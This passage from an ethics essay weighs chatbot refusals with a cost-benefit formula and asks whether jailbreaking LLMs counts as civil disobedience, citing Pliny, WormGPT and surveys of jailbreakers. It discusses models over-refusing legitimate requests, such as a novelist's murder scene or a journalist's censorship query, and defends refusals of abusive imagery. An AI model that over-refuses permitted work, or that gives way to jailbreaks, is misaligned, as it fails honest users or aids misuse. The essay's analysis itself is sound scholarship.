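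Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't provide a way to weigh risks against benefits. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what this would involve.

Suppose a chatbot refuses a certain type of request. Let *p* be the share of those requests that are malicious, *h* the harm from each malicious success, *s* the share of malicious users who would succeed elsewhere anyway, and *b* the value an honest user loses through a refusal. Refusing does more good than harm if

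p × h × (1 − s) > (1 − p) × b

Let *p* be 0.1%, *h* 5,000 and *b* 1. Out of every 1,000 requests, one is malicious and 999 are honest.

| Average per request | If 90% would succeed elsewhere | If 50% would succeed elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm prevented | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Value lost | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Is refusing worthwhile? | No | Yes |

The two sides balance when *s* is about 80%. So people who agree on how many users are malicious and how much harm they do can still disagree about the refusal because they disagree about the alternatives. The complaints from beginners that Hughes and colleagues found suggest *s* is lower for unskilled criminals than for skilled ones, but nobody has measured it for either group.

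The calculation also assumes that any malicious user who gets an answer succeeds. The dark LLMs of 2023 wrote exploits that mostly failed, so this assumption could be far too pessimistic for weak models. If only one in ten of the users who would otherwise fail succeeded with the chatbot's help, the 2.5 in the table would drop to 0.25, and refusing would no longer be worthwhile. The number would rise again with better models.

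Publishing jailbreaks and uncensored models raises *s* by giving malicious users alternatives, which weakens the case for refusing. But someone who releases an uncensored model can't fairly argue that refusals are useless because uncensored models are everywhere without accepting some responsibility for their spread. Arms dealers have long used a similar excuse, that the buyer would only go to someone else. If that's true, the seller's help is less essential and so contributes less in Lepora and Goodin's sense, but it doesn't change whether the seller shares the buyer's purpose.

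A single value for *b* also hides differences between losses. A user losing a joke counts the same as a journalist under censorship losing advice if both losses are valued at 1. The losses also fall on different people. In the example, 999 honest users each lose a little so that someone else doesn't lose 5,000, and some people would accept that exchange even if the total were slightly worse.

### Why some requests shouldn't go into the calculation

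Many people would refuse to make this kind of calculation about sexual images of a real person. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, gives a philosophical basis for that refusal. His example resembles the case of the man who secretly makes sexual images of a colleague, except that the technology guarantees that she will never find out and that nobody else will ever see them. If only harm matters, the man has done nothing wrong, but Kirkpatrick thinks he has wronged her. He compares the man to a trespasser who damages nothing. In his view, people have a right to decide whether others may use their likeness to generate images, and the man has ignored that right.

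Kirkpatrick doesn't discuss chatbot refusals, but his view would change the calculation considerably. The man's enjoyment wouldn't count as a benefit to set against the wrong, because he gets it by wronging the woman. It also wouldn't matter how easily he could get the picture elsewhere. The formula gives almost no reason to refuse when *s* approaches 100%, but on Kirkpatrick's view, a company that makes the image still uses her likeness without her permission.

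Critics can object that this relies on an intuition about a very artificial case. Kirkpatrick concedes that some people see a private deepfake as closer to a sexual fantasy, and that the two intuitions are at a stalemate. He also concedes that his account is for people who already think the act is wrong. In practice, his opponents may not need much persuading, because real images can leak and the marginal-risk framework already puts NCII among the serious cases.

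His account doesn't cover everything a filter for abuse imagery has to deal with. An invented child has no likeness to misuse, so the objection to those pictures has to rest on something else, such as the harm to real victims whose images trained the model. Every filter also makes mistakes, and might block a medical illustration or an adult who wants an altered picture of themselves. A right against abusive images doesn't determine how many harmless pictures a company may block to prevent them, so the company has to weigh the harms on both sides when it sets the filter. But none of the four arguments for dissent gives anyone a claim to the abusive images.

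### Is jailbreaking civil disobedience?

The argument from unaccountable power depends more than the others on calling jailbreaking "dissent", which makes civil disobedience, the best-known form of principled rule-breaking, a useful comparison. In *A Theory of Justice*, the philosopher John Rawls defined civil disobedience as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change a law or government policy. On his account, people who practise it also accept the legal consequences, which shows that they respect the law in general.

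Jailbreaking fits this definition poorly because it usually breaks a contract rather than a law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, many scholars now accept private bodies such as banks and private universities as legitimate targets. But the protesters still break a law, for instance by occupying a bank's lobby, while someone who only violates OpenAI's terms of service does not.

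This weakens the claim less than it seems to. Philosophers have traditionally thought that civil disobedience needs a special justification because citizens have a duty to obey the law, and because a protester in a democracy overrides a majority decision. Nobody has a civic duty to obey OpenAI, and no majority voted for its rules. A jailbreaker therefore needs only a good enough reason to break an agreement with a company, which is easier to find but is also a more modest thing to claim.

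Leaving aside the requirement of lawbreaking, Pliny meets several of the other requirements for civil disobedience. Pliny acts in public, explains why, and wants companies to change what they do. The pseudonym conflicts with Rawls's expectation that protesters act openly. But the philosopher Kimberley Brownlee, who sees civil disobedience as mainly a matter of sincere conviction and communication, allows people to act in secret if they take responsibility afterwards, as Edward Snowden did after leaking documents about American surveillance. Pliny takes responsibility in interviews, though not under a real name.

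Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot privately communicates nothing and doesn't fit either account. The closest category is probably conscientious evasion. The usual example is a man who opposes a war and hides from the draft instead of refusing openly. The philosopher Candice Delmas argues that when many people do this, the combined effect can resemble a protest. A company could in principle learn something from thousands of people trying to get past the same refusal. But evasion has to come from conviction to count as conscientious, and most people in Grosse and Ebert's survey were having fun, exploring or looking for information.

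Playfulness doesn't necessarily disqualify jailbreaking as legitimate dissent. Some scholars count attacks on websites by the hacker collective Anonymous as civil disobedience, even though many participants joined partly for fun. But those attacks had a recognisable political target, such as companies that had cut off services to WikiLeaks. A person who gets a chatbot to swear usually has no such target.

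Delmas also defends what she calls *uncivil* disobedience, principled rule-breaking that is secret, evasive, offensive or violent. The category includes leaks, graffiti and some hacking, and could include publishing a jailbreak. But calling an act uncivil disobedience doesn't justify it. Scholars who use the term insist on judging each type of act separately, so an act's effects on other people still matter.

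The misuse weakens the comparison most through those effects. Typing a prompt is non-violent, but violence is a crude measure of harm. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz pointed out that a lawful strike by ambulance workers could hurt more people than minor vandalism. Rawls thought that interfering with other people's civil liberties obscured a protest's message. Critics of civil disobedience often worry that it encourages others to break the law for worse reasons. A published jailbreak goes further by giving them a working method.

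Rawls argued that, to be justified, civil disobedience should address a serious and long-standing injustice, above all a violation of basic liberties, and that protesters should generally have tried legal means first. A model's refusal to write the novelist's murder scene is not nearly serious enough. Appeals to the companies often achieve little, which helps the jailbreakers' case. But jailbreakers can also switch to an open-weight model without breaking any agreement, and protesters against a law rarely have such an easy alternative.

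A journalist under an authoritarian government who asks a chatbot for help getting around censorship is a better case. In tests by Pattison and colleagues, models helped most often when the body behind the rule was illegitimate, but even then they gave usable help only 32.9% of the time. A journalist who jailbroke the chatbot to get that help would have a strong justification, but the dissent would be against the government. The company's refusal would only be an obstacle, which the company could remove without weakening its protections against fraud.

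### When criminals use the same words

WormGPT's maker defended his product in much the same terms as Hartford, but that doesn't make Hartford's arguments any better or worse. Privacy still matters even if an embezzler cites it to object to bank inspectors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, principled rule-breaking differs from ordinary crime mainly in motive, and WormGPT's maker could use Hartford's language without sharing his reasons. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, since protesters often have something to gain and criminals aren't always selfish.

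But the words do become poor evidence of motive. The legal scholar Kent Greenawalt argued that if officials excuse protesters whose lawbreaking is justified, they will sometimes excuse others by mistake, and people may misjudge what they can get away with. A company that answered every request from a self-described dissenter would have a worse version of this problem, because it often has little besides the user's text to judge by. Because criminals use the same language, honest dissenters have to send identity documents or face refusals they don't deserve. That is unfair to them, but it isn't a reason for the company to take everyone at their word.

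Conduct is a better guide to whether someone is a dissenter or a seller. A dissenter can publish test results without the prompt, or refuse to help people who say they want to commit fraud, but a seller who depends on those people would lose money by doing the same. Conduct can still mislead, since WormGPT's maker also announced limits after a journalist had traced him.
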